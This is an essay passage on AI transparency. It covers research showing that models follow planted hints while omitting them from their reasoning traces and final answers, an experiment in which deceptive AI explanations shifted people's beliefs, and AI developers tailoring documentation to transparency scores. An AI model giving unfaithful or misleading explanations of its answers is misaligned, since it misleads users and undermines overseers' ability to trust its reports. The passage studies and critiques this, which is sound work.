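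Most users see even less than the trace. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that, in 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer. Young suggests that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, which goes beyond the evidence. The prompt asked the models to select one answer, so it was reasonable to reply briefly without explaining the choice. But a person who reads only that reply has no way to know about the hint. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of the reasoning, and a summary might leave out such details too.

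Researchers disagree about what an omission means. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) interprets the results as evidence that traces often rationalise an answer after the fact. It also describes models that make an error in a written calculation and still reach the right answer without writing down a correction. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a trace can be incomplete without being false, because no short text could describe everything that happens inside a large model.

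The researchers ran other tests on traces that didn't mention the hint. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changed, the trace must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also had models write many traces for the same question. With the professor hint, one small Google model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, though two other models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance for less obvious hints.

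Zaman and Srivastava make a good case that researchers shouldn't call a trace unfaithful just because it omits a hint. Their argument is less reassuring for users, who normally see one trace. If each attempt had the same independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 attempts would mention it almost 90% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), but a user who saw one trace would usually not see it mentioned. If an applicant reads that her debts were too high, when her postcode also tipped the decision, the incomplete explanation misleads her in practice as much as a false one would, because she will pay off a loan and may be rejected again.

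Traces can be unfaithful even when no one has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes research by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a leading model can answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. Each answer can come with sensible-looking reasons, so only someone who asks both questions will notice the problem. One of the paper's own examples of an unfaithful explanation comes from a model that attributed its choice of the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* to the show's popularity.

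People don't seem to notice when an explanation is unfaithful. According to Palod and colleagues, Sharma and colleagues found that people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations just as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a language model's default explanations overestimated how accurate it was.

### How persuasive is a false explanation?

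*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harm a bad explanation can do. In the experiment, 589 people rated statements such as news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then called each statement true or false, and people could revise their rating. Some saw only this verdict, and others also saw a reason for it. The researchers got the reasons by asking GPT-3, an early language model, to complete the sentence "This is true because" or "This is false because", regardless of whether the statement was true.

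In the researchers' statistical model, a wrong verdict by itself raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or more than 40% each. Earlier experiments on skin cancer and other tasks had found that explanations can make people accept more wrong answers. In this experiment, deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did.

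That last result may arise because people already lean towards the truth, which leaves deceptive explanations more room to change their minds than honest ones. The researchers, who hadn't planned the comparison, suggest instead that false explanations may be more novel or emotional. The finding that explanations strengthen the effect of a wrong verdict is more secure, because it comes from comparing wrong verdicts with and without an explanation.

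The word "deceptive" also suggests more intent than the experiment involved, since GPT-3 merely completed a sentence. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer and then writes reasons for it produces much the same kind of explanation. However, the researchers generated several explanations for each headline and kept the best, so ordinary explanations from a model that weak would probably have persuaded fewer people, though today's models write far better.

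Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict had less effect, and Danry and colleagues conclude that people should learn to recognise them. This would help only against bad arguments. A logical explanation can still start from a false claim, which a non-expert often can't check. Participants who did well on a standard test of careful thinking weren't significantly better protected, and MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) adds that some people who were confident in their own knowledge were more easily misled.

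A better safeguard is an explanation that someone can test against the system. If the screen says "decline: monthly debts exceed 45% of income", a loan officer could lower the debts to 44% and run the application again. If the model still recommends rejection, debts can't be the whole reason. *Would this change your answer?* applies the same idea to language models by changing the input and checking whether the explanation predicted the effect. For some questions, a model can write a small program whose output becomes the answer, so anyone can see the steps that produced it. Young notes that this approach, which Lyu and colleagues call Faithful CoT, doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning. A patient who asks whether to worry about a mole, for example, would still get a paragraph she can't test.

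### When companies write for the scorer

Critics often suspect that companies write documentation to satisfy whoever grades it, and that nobody checks whether it is true. Evidence supports parts of this suspicion.

The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index rose after companies saw their provisional results, which shows that companies respond to being scored. But the rise doesn't show that any of them gamed the index, because the index is meant to draw out information, and what they added may have been true and useful.

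The evidence of gaming is stronger in other industries, as with the responses to health-care report cards and sesame labelling described earlier. Open-washing is perhaps the nearest equivalent in AI.

There is also good evidence that checking can be weak, as it was in New York City's enforcement of its hiring law. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring showed that even sincere claims need checking.

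AI developers may be raising their transparency scores without improving their models or conduct, but this remains a suspicion. Nobody seems to have tested it by comparing companies whose scores rose with companies whose scores didn't, to see whether the first group's models then did better in independent tests.

*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes documents that are easier to check. Every claim about a medical model would link to a logged event, such as a test run. The log would identify each dataset and model version by a *hash*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A hospital could then confirm that the model it received is the one the developer tested, even if patient privacy prevents it from seeing the training data.

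The proposal also makes it harder for developers to choose flattering figures. A developer would report how many test notes count as near-copies of training data at every level of similarity. With a single cut-off of its own choosing, it might make the overlap look small.

But a hash can't show that a test was well designed, or that the developer logged the tests it failed. Imanov and colleagues also want to measure how complete each document is and block a release if the figure drops. That gives developers another score to aim for when they write the documents. They have demonstrated the system only on artificial patient notes, so we don't know whether it would change how a company behaves under commercial pressure.

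Random checks would make it riskier for companies to tailor their disclosures to whoever scores them, and the checks needn't cover every claim. Suppose a system card makes 100 claims and five are false. An auditor who checks ten at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one false claim, and one who checks 30 has about an 84% chance. A company that can't predict which claims the auditor will pick has a reason to get all of them right, provided that a false one would hurt it.

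### Does secrecy mislead people more?

Taken together, the experiments suggest that disclosure is most likely to make people overconfident under these conditions:

- Readers can't see what is missing, and seldom find out later that they guessed wrong.
- The company or adviser gains from readers' confidence and loses little by exaggerating.
- Readers can't test an explanation against what the system does.
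- A score rewards a company for making a statement, and nobody checks a sample of the statements.

A patient using a medical chatbot may well face all of these conditions at once, while a regulator with the power to demand records can avoid most of them.

Defenders of transparency might reply that people who know nothing about a company can also be badly wrong about it. The model of silent developers supports them. If no developer could publish a score, readers would rate every developer at 50 and be wrong by 25 points on average. If developers can publish, and half the readers take silence to mean 50, two thirds of developers publish and readers rate those correctly. The average error falls to about 7 points. Even the trusting readers' average error falls, from 25 points to 11, because they now rate the publishing developers correctly and still rate the silent ones at 50.

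The same figures show how disclosure can leave people both better informed and more overconfident. When no developer discloses anything, readers overrate the bad developers and underrate the good ones by equal amounts, so the average rating is right. When disclosure is voluntary, readers no longer underrate anyone, but they still overrate the developers that disclose nothing, so the average rating is nearly 6 points too high.

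Trusting readers can make larger errors than they would under secrecy if the rest of a document impresses them. Suppose a long, professional system card leads them to assume a score of 80 on a test it doesn't mention. Developers whose systems score below 53 would then leave out their scores, and the trusting readers' average error would be about 28 points. Nobody has measured whether system cards have an effect this strong. In one study, a short model card made an AI system seem slightly less trustworthy than a long one did, which suggests that length may have some effect of this kind.

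In two of the experiments, people did worse with more information. Estimators made larger errors when they knew about the adviser's conflict of interest, and a wrong verdict misled people more when it came with an explanation. But participants could only decide how much to believe. They couldn't change advisers, warn the next person or complain, which disclosure is supposed to make possible. Secrecy can also keep people overconfident, as the tobacco companies' hidden research did, and customers who hear nothing about a developer's failed tests have no reason to be wary.

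The reply is therefore strong for facts about a company's conduct, such as incidents, failed tests and who paid the auditor, but much weaker for the reasons a chatbot gives with an answer. A company that stops showing users persuasive explanations it can't verify hides nothing from a court or a regulator, which can still ask for the logs.
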